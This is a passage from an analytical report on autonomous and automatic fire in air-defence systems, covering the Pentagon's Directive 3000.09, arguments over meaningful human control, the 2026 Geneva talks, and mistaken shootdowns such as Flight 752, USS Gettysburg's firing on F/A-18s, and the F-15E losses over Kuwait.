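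If the board was right, Lohatla is a poor example of a machine choosing the wrong target, because the gun had no track or aircraft to misidentify. A rule requiring human approval for each shot would not have saved the soldiers, because no person or machine had decided to fire at them. Better inspection after repairs, or a drill that kept people out of the gun's reach while it was loaded, might have saved them.

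### What the American directive covers

The most detailed public rules on automatic fire are American. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Paul Scharre, who later described the Aegis firing modes, led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, according to his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

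The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Such a system is operator-supervised if operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of aircraft.

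Under these definitions, Aegis in Auto-Special and Patriot in automatic mode are operator-supervised autonomous weapons, because the crew sets criteria and the computer picks the targets that meet them. In semi-automatic mode, the same equipment is semi-autonomous. For review purposes, a system with both modes counts as autonomous even if its crews never use the automatic one.

The directive's definitions do not depend on whether a weapon uses artificial intelligence, so they cover a weapon that follows if-then rules from the 1980s as well as one that uses a neural network.

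Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The officials must check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that operators can easily understand the controls, and that engineers can quickly reprogram a system that does not behave as intended. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. The Congressional Research Service (2026) described the same arrangements in March.

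### The exemption for defending bases and ships

Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx do not need this senior review when used for their main purpose. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that fire at "materiel targets" and are used "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The weapons must be defending a staffed installation or a crewed platform, such as a ship.

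The exemption was narrower in 2012, as the Department of Defense's earlier wording shows.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Any except humans | Materiel |
| Defending a base | Static defence of "manned installations" | Also allows a networked weapon located elsewhere |
| Defending a ship or vehicle with people aboard | Weapon must be on board | Weapon may be elsewhere on a network |
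| Defending an uncrewed vehicle or vessel | Not in the exemption | Exempt |

The last row shows the largest change. For uncrewed vehicles, the 2023 text requires an operator to supervise and limits the targets to materiel, but it drops the condition that the attack be time-critical or a saturation attack. Automatic fire is usually justified on the grounds that people would die while an operator was deciding, which does not apply to a boat with no one aboard. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that adding the provision for uncrewed vehicles made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

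The exemption covers "time-critical or saturation" attacks, so either condition is enough. Iraq never mounted a saturation attack on Patriot in 2003, but any single ballistic missile is time-critical. A battery that faced nine missiles among 41,000 friendly flights would have met this condition all nine times. The exemption depends on how fast the threat is, not on how many friendly aircraft are nearby, although their number largely determines how often a computer's alarms are false.

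Exempt weapons still have to meet the rest of the directive. Their designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The armed services must test them realistically, review their legality and certify that operators have had suitable training. Officials must record why a weapon qualifies for the exemption, and commanders may not use the weapon in ways the exemption doesn't cover without going through the senior review.

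Upgrades to an exempt weapon can also avoid the senior review if the weapon's intended use stays within the exemption. In principle, engineers could replace Patriot's classification software with a machine-learning system, and the change would need testing but not the three officials' approval.

### Arguments over the exemption

The argument for the exemption is that defensive systems operate within limits that a roaming autonomous weapon would lack. The crew knows the place it is defending and can study the local air traffic in advance. The targets are machines, and a person monitors the system and can order it to hold fire. An attack may also leave no time for approval, and the people most endangered by a late shot are often the operators and their shipmates. Requiring three officials in Washington to approve every new ship's gun would also take up much of their time with weapons that navies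 have used since 1980.

Some of these limits are weaker than they sound. The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of "materiel", which has long included aircraft, so restricting fire to materiel protects soldiers on foot but not aircrew. "Local" is also imprecise. It fits a Phalanx gun that covers a radius of 1.5 km, but less obviously fits a Patriot battery that hit a Tornado at nearly 18,000 ft. The ability to stop the system helps only if the operator knows that something is wrong. In April 2003, a Patriot crew could abort missiles in flight but did not know that the missiles were heading for an American jet.

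The directive requires "appropriate" human judgement, but its glossary does not define "appropriate". Hawley found the same defect in the Army's older rule of "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined. A flexible word has some advantage, since the right amount of human judgement differs between a quiet patrol and a mass raid. But it also lets a programme claim that it complies as long as someone is sitting at the console, which is how officials treated Patriot, according to Hawley.

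The directive's more specific provisions would do more to prevent another accident like the F/A-18 shootdown. They require controls to show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, and to give "transparent feedback on system status". A reviewer who applied both requirements strictly should reject an arrangement like the 2003 standby, which gave the tactical director no reminder of the firing mode.

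Compliance with Directive 3000.09 is hard to judge from outside. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon had disclosed little about how it applied the directive to specific weapons. In 2017, more than four years after the directive took effect, the Pentagon's own testers found Patriot training inadequate. Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers.

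### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum ordering the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, so the directive's 2023 wording may no longer be in force.

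A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a U.S. senator, warned the defence secretary that a hurried update could endanger American troops, allies and partners. He asked what would reduce the risk if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Patriot's record gives him good reason for concern. Tests before 2003 had shown that it misclassified tracks, and the airmen it later shot down by mistake were American and British.

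Analysts also disagree about how far the definitions need to change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for a modest update. CSIS wanted the definition to treat the whole chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system. That would suit modern air defence, in which one unit's radar can guide another unit's missile and no single launcher "selects" the target.

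Pentagon policy on drones has been moving towards faster approval. In a memo dated 5 November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The memo covers approvals to buy and use such weapons and keeps legal reviews, so it does not loosen any firing mode. But an official who must report each refusal has a reason to refuse less often. If nobody has to log the risk to passing aircraft in the same way, the records will make caution look worse than it is.

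### Whether human control has become meaningless

Outside the Pentagon, the usual standard is "meaningful human control". In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the British group Article 36 with making the idea central to the debate. From 2013 the group argued that international law should require such control over individual attacks.

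Campaigners were mostly concerned with future weapons, but Bode and Watts (2021) argued in *Meaning-less Human Control* that air defence had already weakened the standard of meaningful human control. They catalogued automated features in 28 air defence systems and studied failures involving four of them, including the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 and Patriot's shootdowns of friendly aircraft. They wrote that the armed forces of at least 89 countries use air defence systems, and that most people in the debate assume these systems are harmless because they operate within strict limits.

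Bode and Watts think human control of air defence systems has become meaningless. Operators often cannot deliberate, because the systems are too fast and complex and the work is too demanding. Their control has also shrunk over the years as designers gave the computer one task after another, leaving operators with roles that are "minimal but impossibly complex". Bode and Watts add that this practice has set an unspoken norm for how much human involvement is acceptable. No government proposed or voted for the norm, but they fear it will undercut any written rules diplomats agree on.

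"Meaning-less Human Control" (Bode and Watts, 2021) proposes three conditions for meaningful control, besides the power to abort. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation around them, and be able to examine the computer's judgement instead of simply trusting it. These conditions are useful for analysing what went wrong in earlier cases.

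| | Iran Air 655, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the system | Partly; an operator left the IFF device pointing at the airport | No; training had not covered misclassification | No; the director did not know or forgot the firing mode |
| Understood the situation | No; the captain thought the aircraft was diving | No; the battery could not see the wider air traffic | No; the radar plane's identification was not on the crews' tracks |
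| Could examine the track | Yes, but nobody near the captain read its height | Barely; the IFF check repeated the computer's own evidence | Briefly, but the operator did not look at its data |

People approved the shot at the airliner and, almost certainly, the one at the Tornado, so whether the conditions were met is a better guide to poor control than the firing mode. Approval by someone who meets none of the conditions provides little more control than a veto that nobody uses.

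The claim that control has steadily shrunk is less convincing. Safeguard was nearly autonomous in the 1970s, before most of the systems now in use existed. After 2003 the Air Force took authority over Patriot's shots, and the Army taught crews to question the computer. Bode and Watts acknowledge some changes of this kind but call them tactical. Their four sets of cases are all failures, so they can show how control breaks down but not how often it does so among the many crews that never shoot down the wrong aircraft.

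### Replies to Bode and Watts

An article in Modern War Institute, published at West Point, does not address the study directly but points out that designers and campaign planners also exercise control, long before anyone fires. The officers who write the doctrine statements on an Aegis ship, for example, have far more time to think than any operator will have during an attack.

Bode and Watts consider control at the moment of use decisive, and the evidence from Patriot mostly supports them. The people who set the battery's criteria for anti-radiation missiles could not have known that a particular Tornado would lose its IFF that night. Good rules made in advance reduce the number of mistakes that reach the console, but a person there still has to catch the rest.

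A second argument, in War on the Rocks, is that a human in the loop makes some systems work worse, such as ship self-defence, and that human control may be an illusion that distracts people from better ways to make a weapon safe. The Vincennes case offers some support, since the ship's data were accurate and the crew misread them. But in 2003, crews who doubted their screens reportedly held fire on false missiles, and a fully automatic battery would have lacked that check. Whether a person helps depends on whether the person or the computer has better information.

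Bode and Watts want international law to treat their three conditions as hard limits. The saturation attack is the hardest problem for this proposal, because a crew facing a fast, low missile may have only a few seconds, too little time to examine a track. If applied strictly, the conditions would ban automatic fire in the one situation where even Hawley accepts it.

They might avoid this result by applying the conditions to the raid instead of to each missile. An officer would confirm from outside sources that the raid was real, check where friendly aircraft were, and then turn on automatic mode for a few minutes. That would be a real human decision, and a much better informed one than eight hurried approvals. But the officer would not control each shot, and a friendly pilot who strayed into the area would have very little protection. Much of the disagreement about "meaningful" control is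 over whether approving automatic fire for a whole raid is enough.

### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms and has 128 member states. A group of government experts has done most of the work. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

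The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

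*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed through the last night. A proposed "protocol", which would have been binding, became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they were gone. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028.

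Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, and he blames both countries in his headline, although by his own account it was Russia that refused the final compromises. Reuters confirms the main point, that the agreement leaves open whether any future rules will be binding. The states have committed only to keep working on a text, and each keeps its veto, so the Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, was generous in calling the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks.

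The decision does not affect ships or batteries in automatic mode. A future instrument could, because the talks cover weapons that can identify and engage targets with varying degrees of autonomy, which includes existing air defences. Governments that own such systems would presumably insist on an exemption like the American one. Negotiators would then face the same questions about what counts as local defence and whether a crewed aircraft is a permissible target.

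### What Trump and Xi agreed

The day before the Geneva talks ended, U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that President Trump and President Xi Jinping of China had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two presidents had just met in Shenzhen.

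Bessent gave this account in an interview, which is weaker evidence of what the two leaders agreed than a signed text would be. The scope of the agreement is also unclear. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) described it as covering "major" military decisions and noted that neither side had explained how it would work. Firing one interceptor at one missile may not count as a major decision, though destroying an airliner would certainly be seen as one afterwards. The fixed rules in Aegis and the older logic in Patriot may not count as AI.

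"Involved" is also much weaker than "approve". A captain who turns on Auto-Special and watches the screen is involved in whatever the ship then shoots at, even without approving each shot. Both countries could therefore keep all their automatic modes and still honour the agreement as Bessent described it.

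## Mistaken shootdowns under threat of retaliation, 2019–2026

Between 2019 and 2026, armed forces mistakenly fired on a helicopter, two airliners, a drone and several fighter jets. In many of these cases, the shooter's own side or an ally had attacked the enemy hours or days earlier, and the crew expected retaliation. A person decided to fire in every case where the public evidence is good enough to tell.

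### Srinagar and Tehran

On 26 February 2019 Indian jets bombed what India called a militant camp at Balakot, in Pakistan. Pakistan's air force struck back the next morning. During the fighting, an Indian missile battery at Srinagar air base shot down an Indian Mi-17 helicopter returning to the base. Six airmen and a civilian on the ground died. India's air force chief admitted the mistake that October. According to Indian press accounts of the court of inquiry, the helicopter's IFF was off, the ground staff and the aircrew had communicated badly, and an officer at the base cleared the shot. The officer's clearance makes this in effect a semi-automatic engagement, although India has not published the battery's mode or how long the officer had to decide.

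More is known about Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which Iran shot down on the morning of 8 January 2020. Five days after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and put its air defences on alert for an American counterattack. About four hours later, a Revolutionary Guard crew near Tehran fired two missiles at the Boeing 737, which had just taken off, killing all 176 people on board.

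The crew was operating a Tor, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radar and short-range missiles. Iran's civil aviation authority concluded that the soldiers had not realigned the vehicle with north after moving it. Every bearing on the screen was therefore wrong by more than 100 degrees, and an airliner climbing away from Tehran seemed to be flying towards the city. The operator mistook it for a cruise missile. He tried to report it to his command centre, but the message did not get through, and he fired without permission.

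A Revolutionary Guard commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide. By the authority's timeline, he had longer, though still less than a minute. In either case, he had a deadline because he thought he was looking at a missile. Canadian investigators, who had no access to the evidence in Iran, found no sign that anyone had planned the attack. They put much of the blame on senior officials, who had left the airspace open to airliners while expecting American missiles.

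### The frigate Hessen

In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen was in the Red Sea with a European Union mission to protect merchant ships from the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen. The United States and Britain bombed Houthi targets on 24 February. Two days later, Hessen fired two Standard missiles at a drone that turned out to be an American MQ-9 Reaper. Both missiles missed, reportedly because of a technical fault.

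Hessen's crew looked for evidence outside its own ship, which the crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 could not easily do. According to the German defence ministry, Hessen's crew asked the allies in the area about the drone, and none of them claimed it. The Reaper reportedly belonged to a separate American operation and was not responding to IFF queries. The check was sensible, but it could reveal only aircraft that the allies it asked knew about. It also shows that people were deliberating over the shot, so the ship was almost certainly not firing automatically.

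### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

The Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of a group of ships led by the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. On its fourth night back with the group in the Red Sea, it mistook two of the carrier's F/A-18 Super Hornets for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at them.

In December 2025, the Navy released its 152-page investigation with many of the conclusions blacked out. The table follows the account in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Times are in GMT, in which the date was still 21 December.

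| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | Truman launches air strikes on Yemen |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16, the radio network on which ships and jets share tracks, is down |
| Later that evening | The Houthis retaliate sooner than expected, and commanders reassign returning strike jets to air defence |
| 23:25 | The strike group's lawyer notices friendly symbols where the display had shown a missile; someone radios "Stop shooting at us" |
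| 23:25–23:26 | Gettysburg fires one missile at each of two jets |
| Almost 23:30 | The battle watch captain has still not ordered anyone to hold fire |

The first jet had been refuelling other aircraft and was coming in to land. Its two airmen watched the launch and assumed Gettysburg was shooting at a drone. When the missile reached the top of its climb and turned towards them, they ejected, and the pilot heard it explode as his parachute opened. The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and then another launch. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the pilot lit the afterburners and asked for one more second before ejecting. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the jet. Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

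A hold-fire order could hardly have saved the first jet, because the alarm and both launches came within about a minute. But nobody gave one for almost five minutes, while other friendly aircraft might still have been in the air. TWZ reports that people called for a ceasefire, but that others ignored the calls or did not hear them.

### Why the jets looked like missiles

A returning carrier jet can be identified as friendly in many ways, and nearly all of them failed that night, so no single fault explains the mistake.

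| What should have identified the jets | What happened |
|---|---|
| IFF | Gettysburg's equipment had recurrent faults, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working |
| Link 16 | Performance had been poor for weeks, with several outages in the last hours |
| The cruiser's own radar | The crew had reduced its coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots |
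| An E-2D radar plane overhead | Its radar had problems |
| The air defence plan | Nobody had fully approved it or sent it to every unit, and Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strikes |
| Reports of jets landing | Some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft was already back on the carrier |

The mistaken belief in the last row was probably the most harmful. If all the friendly jets have landed, an unidentified track approaching the carrier during a missile attack is almost certainly a missile. The crew labelled the two jets "unknown" and reasoned from that label. Their reasoning would have been sound if IFF and Link 16 had been working, as the sailors on watch assumed.

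The captain, Justin Hodges, had recognised part of the danger. He told investigators that the decision to reassign strike jets to air defence surprised him, and he called his superiors that evening to object. The change put more aircraft in the air, on tasks his crew had not planned for.

The investigation also blamed poor preparation. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the strike group. An official on the group's staff complained that a joint exercise had lasted two days, so the ships went through a list of tasks with no chance to repeat those that went wrong. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists a lack of joint training, cohesion across the group and "forceful backup" on the cruiser. In the Navy, forceful backup means crew members speaking up, and insisting,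 when someone senior is making a mistake. On Vincennes, by contrast, one officer had called out that the track might be an airliner.

### Whether Aegis fired by itself

Neither the Navy's summary nor the press accounts name the Aegis setting that Gettysburg was using. The evidence suggests semi-automatic fire. The investigators wrote about the captain's "decision to shoot" and "decision to engage", and judged whether he had enough information at the time. If a doctrine statement in Auto-Special had launched the missiles, they would probably have asked whether he should have activated the statement while jets were landing. The remedies the Navy has described concern IFF, data links and training, not automatic fire.

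The evidence could also fit an automatic mode. Activating an Auto-Special rule is itself a captain's decision, and crews write such rules for threats like anti-ship cruise missiles. The third jet does not settle the question, because the crew could have withheld approval in semi-automatic mode or stopped the system in time in automatic mode. Still, there is no public evidence that an automatic mode was active, so claims that Gettysburg's combat system shot down a jet on its own are unsupported.

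Automatic mode would probably have produced the same result or a worse one. The tracks were unidentified and heading for the carrier, so an automatic firing rule meant for cruise missiles might well have applied to all three jets. Because firing required human approval, the crew had a chance to ask whether the carrier still had aircraft in the air, but nobody used it effectively.

### The verdict on the captain

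Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, found that the captain, Hodges, was wrong to fire given the information available to him. According to TWZ, the report called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent". Hakimzadeh also found that Hodges had little grasp of the situation, that his combat information centre team could not help him regain it, and that people at several levels could have prevented the shots.

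In 1988 the Navy found that the captain of Vincennes had acted prudently, partly because it applied a different test. Fogarty asked whether Captain Rogers had acted reasonably on what his crew told him, much of which was false. Hakimzadeh's wording covers everything the captain could have known, including the poor state of his equipment, which he was supposed to understand and allow for. Rogers might have failed that test too, since his ship's displays showed the airliner's correct height. The new test is harder for captains to meet, but it is better suited to preventing accidents because it makes them responsible for finding out whether their IFF works before they need it.

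The investigation put only part of the blame on the ship. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded the fleet, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk accumulated in the strike group. The Navy had relieved Hodges of command in January 2025. It has refused to say what other penalties it imposed, so it is impossible to tell whether officers as senior as Wikoff were penalised. According to the investigators, the airmen were upset that nobody seemed to be held accountable or to be preventing a repeat, which is why their accounts appeared on social media months before the official report.

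### Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243

Three days after the Gettysburg shootdown, Russian air defences damaged an Azerbaijani airliner trying to land at Grozny during a Ukrainian drone attack. The aircraft crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin said that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft. Russia has not published the firing mode, how long the air-defence crew had to decide or what it saw on its screen, so the case cannot be used as evidence for or against automatic fire. As in Tehran, the authorities had let airliners keep flying where they expected an attack.

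### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran answered with missiles, drones and aircraft against American bases around the Gulf. At about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March, three American F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait. U.S. Central Command blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six airmen ejected and were in stable condition.

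Many people took "air defenses" to mean a Patriot battery, since Kuwait has several and Patriots had shot down friendly jets before. On 5 March, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) still described a general consensus that a Patriot was responsible, and connected the loss to the dispute over fully automated weapons. But Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* pointed out that the official wording did not specify whether the weapon was on the ground or in the air.

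By then the Wall Street Journal had reported a different version of events, and Air & Space Forces Magazine had published an account similar to the Journal's. According to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), their sources said a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles soon after several Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace.

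The physical evidence fits this version better. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) argued that a heavy ground-launched missile usually does more damage than the videos showed, and that six survivors from three jets suggested small warheads hitting from behind. One F-15E was flying straight and level when it was hit. Its crew would probably have manoeuvred if they had been warned of a radar-guided missile, but a heat-seeking Sidewinder gives no such warning. A later, unauthenticated video, described in TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026), shows an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E.

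The Kuwaiti pilot is therefore the likely shooter, but this is unconfirmed. In June, Naylor's *F-15E pilot downed over Iran had been shot down a month prior* (2026) gave the same account, based on current and former Air Force officials. (The story was about one of the American pilots, whom Iran shot down in another F-15E on 3 April.) The same month, Binnie's *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (2026) said the claim that one F/A-18 hit all three jets was uncorroborated. In October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the losses only as friendly fire.

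If a fighter pilot did fire, automatic mode played no part. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that the jet's computer follows the target, points the Sidewinder at it and displays a cue to shoot, but the missile launches only when the pilot pulls the trigger. He could imagine a pilot doing that by accident once, but not three times.

Nobody has publicly explained why the pilot would have mistaken the F-15Es for enemy aircraft. A failed IFF exchange could partly explain it, but Western air forces normally require pilots to identify an aircraft by sight when other means fail, and this pilot seems to have been close enough to do so. The former F/A-18 pilot's best guess, which he himself found barely plausible, was that a ground controller had directed the pilot to the wrong jets and the pilot "[had] seen what he wanted to see". Another fighter pilot raised the possibility of a deliberate attack,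 for which no official has offered evidence. Three months after the incident, The Aviationist's *F-15E Pilot Downed Over Iran Had Also Survived Kuwaiti Friendly Fire Shootdown* (2026) still listed the failure to identify the jets first among the matters left unexplained.

On Iranian state television, three men who said they were Iranian pilots claimed to have bombed Camp Buehring, an American base in Kuwait, from two F-5 fighters, and to have caused the confusion. They had an obvious interest in taking credit for the loss of three American jets. But enemy aircraft were a real danger in the Gulf that week, when a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian bombers on their way to the air base at Al Udeid, and it was reasonable for a Kuwaiti pilot to expect to meet an Iranian jet.

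An opinion piece in Defense Daily, *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, blames the lack of a shared air picture and argues that Kuwaiti operators followed their procedures correctly. That explanation would make sense for a crew who see only tracks from inside a cabin, but it is harder to apply to a pilot who could see the jets, unless a controller with an incomplete air picture had sent him after them.

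Later in the same war, an American F-16 went down near the coast of Oman on 4 December 2026, after Iranian drone and missile attacks in and near the Strait of Hormuz. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, quotes Central Command's preliminary finding that another American aircraft had targeted it. The loss therefore does not belong with the missile-defence cases. The pilot ejected and is in good condition. It is not clear whether anything hit the jet.

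### Intercepts that worked

Crews made most of these mistakes in campaigns where they also stopped many real attacks. In October 2023 the destroyer USS Carney shot down 15 drones and four cruise missiles from Yemen in about ten hours. That averages about one target every half hour, slow enough for a crew to approve each shot, although they did not arrive evenly spaced.

USS Gravely had far less time. On 30 January 2024 a Houthi anti-ship missile got past the destroyer's longer-range defences and came within about a mile, or about five seconds at 300 m/s, before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it. The Navy has not said whether the gun was in automatic mode, but it very likely was, because an operator probably could not have fired in time unless they were already watching that missile with a finger on the button. The incident is the best recent argument for having an automatic mode, which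 the captain of USS Stark had preferred not to use.

By the time of the Gettysburg shootdown, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times, according to a chart in the investigation. In January 2025 Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, the head of the Navy's surface forces, gave a count of what his ships had fired in the campaign. It included 120 Standard Missile-2s, the type that Gettysburg used. If the count includes the two shots at the Super Hornets, one in 60 of these missiles went towards a friendly jet. Ships sometimes fire two missiles at one target, and if they did so every time except against the jets, the share of targets that were friendly would be

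2 ÷ (118 ÷ 2 + 2) = 2 ÷ 61 ≈ 3.3%

or about one in 30. In 2003, two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. The Navy's record is much better on this measure, although both figures rest on only two mistakes.

The rate on the night itself was far worse, since two of the six publicly known targets were the strike group's own jets. The group shot down the other four, two cruise missiles and two drones, according to a U.S. official who spoke to TWZ (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*). The Houthis claimed to have launched 17 cruise missiles and eight drones (Fortune, 2024), but they also claimed to have shot down the F/A-18 and often exaggerated. By the American count, the attack was serious but hardly a saturation attack, and a crew that faced two cruise missiles in one evening should have had time to ask the carrier which of its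 jets were still out.

Patriot's busiest night before the 2026 war came in June 2025. The day after American bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites, Iran fired 14 ballistic missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, and American and Qatari crews stopped all but one, by President Trump's count. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the crews had about two minutes to stop the missiles. They hit no friendly aircraft, but there were almost no aircraft in the sky to mistake for missiles, because Qatar had closed its airspace beforehand and the Americans had moved most of their aircraft away.

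### Whether striking first makes mistakes likelier

The idea that mistakes follow a first strike looks convincing when the cases are set side by side.

| Mistaken engagement | Latest attack by the shooter's side | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mi-17, 2019 | Indian air raid on Balakot | Just over 30 hours |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Iranian missiles fired at bases in Iraq | About 4 hours |
| Hessen, 2024 | American and British air raids; Germany took no part | About 2 days |
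| Gettysburg, 2024 | Truman's strikes on Yemen | About 6 hours |
| Flight 8243, 2024 | Russia was attacking Ukraine almost daily | Not meaningful |
| F-15Es, 2026 | American and Israeli attack on Iran | About 2 days |

Only three of the six cases strictly fit the pattern, meaning that the shooter's own armed forces had struck within the previous two days and expected a reply. Hessen and the Kuwaiti pilot risked retaliation for what their allies had done. Who struck first also depends on where one starts counting, since Iran fired its missiles in 2020 in reply to the killing of Soleimani.

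Coincidence could explain some of the pattern. In a long campaign, a mistake on any day is likely to come soon after a strike. Suppose that a force attacks on one day in three, at random. The chance that it has attacked on a given day or on either of the two days before is

1 − (2/3)³ = 1 − 8/27 ≈ 70%

so an interval of two days means little in a war like the Red Sea campaign. It means more for India in 2019 and Iran in 2020. Neither country was in the habit of attacking its opponent openly from the air, so chance is a poor explanation for an interval of hours.

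A list of accidents also leaves out the engagements in which no friendly aircraft was hit. The crews at Al Udeid fired one day after an American strike and hit none. In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in reply to an Israeli air strike in Damascus 12 days earlier. The delay gave the defenders time to coordinate. Fighters from several countries operated alongside ground batteries and ships, and none of those countries reported losing an aircraft to friendly fire.

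On this evidence, a recent strike raises the risk of a mistaken shootdown but does not make one likely. People who expect retaliation are quicker to see an attack in an ambiguous track, which probably mattered most in Tehran. An air strike also sends out friendly aircraft that have to return through the defended airspace, perhaps just as the enemy's missiles arrive. Gettysburg and the Patriot crews of 2003 faced this problem.

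A side that strikes first chooses when to attack, so it knows roughly when its air defences will be under the most strain. It can close the airspace, give every ship and battery the schedule of returning jets, and test its IFF before the first aircraft leaves. Qatar and the United States took some of these precautions before the attack on Al Udeid. Iran did not close its airspace in 2020, and Truman launched its strikes without including its own air defence ship in the planning.

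### What forces changed, and what they may automate next

Navy officials told reporters in December 2025 that they had spent more than $55 million since the Gettysburg shootdown on correcting faults in Aegis, and had started 15 training initiatives. The IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. More than 30 American warships had fought in the campaign, and others among them could presumably have made the same mistake. Hakimzadeh recommended sending his report to dozens of Navy units. Officials said they were still working through the software fixes. Whether sailors now get a warning when IFF stops working would be a better test of those fixes than the amount spent.

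These measures leave the decision to fire to a person but automate more of the identification that precedes it. The Defense Daily piece also calls for more automated identification, through a shared air picture.

Newer interceptors could let crews decide later whether to destroy a target. In 2025 the Navy began equipping destroyers with small interceptor drones, including the Roadrunner, which Anduril designed to fly back and land if it isn't needed. A crew could launch one at an unidentified track immediately and keep trying to identify the track while the drone flew. Because the launch would not commit the crew to destroying the target, there would be a good case for letting the computer launch by itself and requiring human approval only for the final attack.

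That would give operators more time without taking the decision away from them, but the gain is smaller than it looks because an Aegis crew can already destroy a Standard missile in flight. The main difference is that the crew would lose less by changing its mind. It also helps only if somebody keeps checking the target's identity after the launch. In the Red Sea, almost five minutes passed between the first report that Gettysburg was firing on friendly jets and any order to stop.
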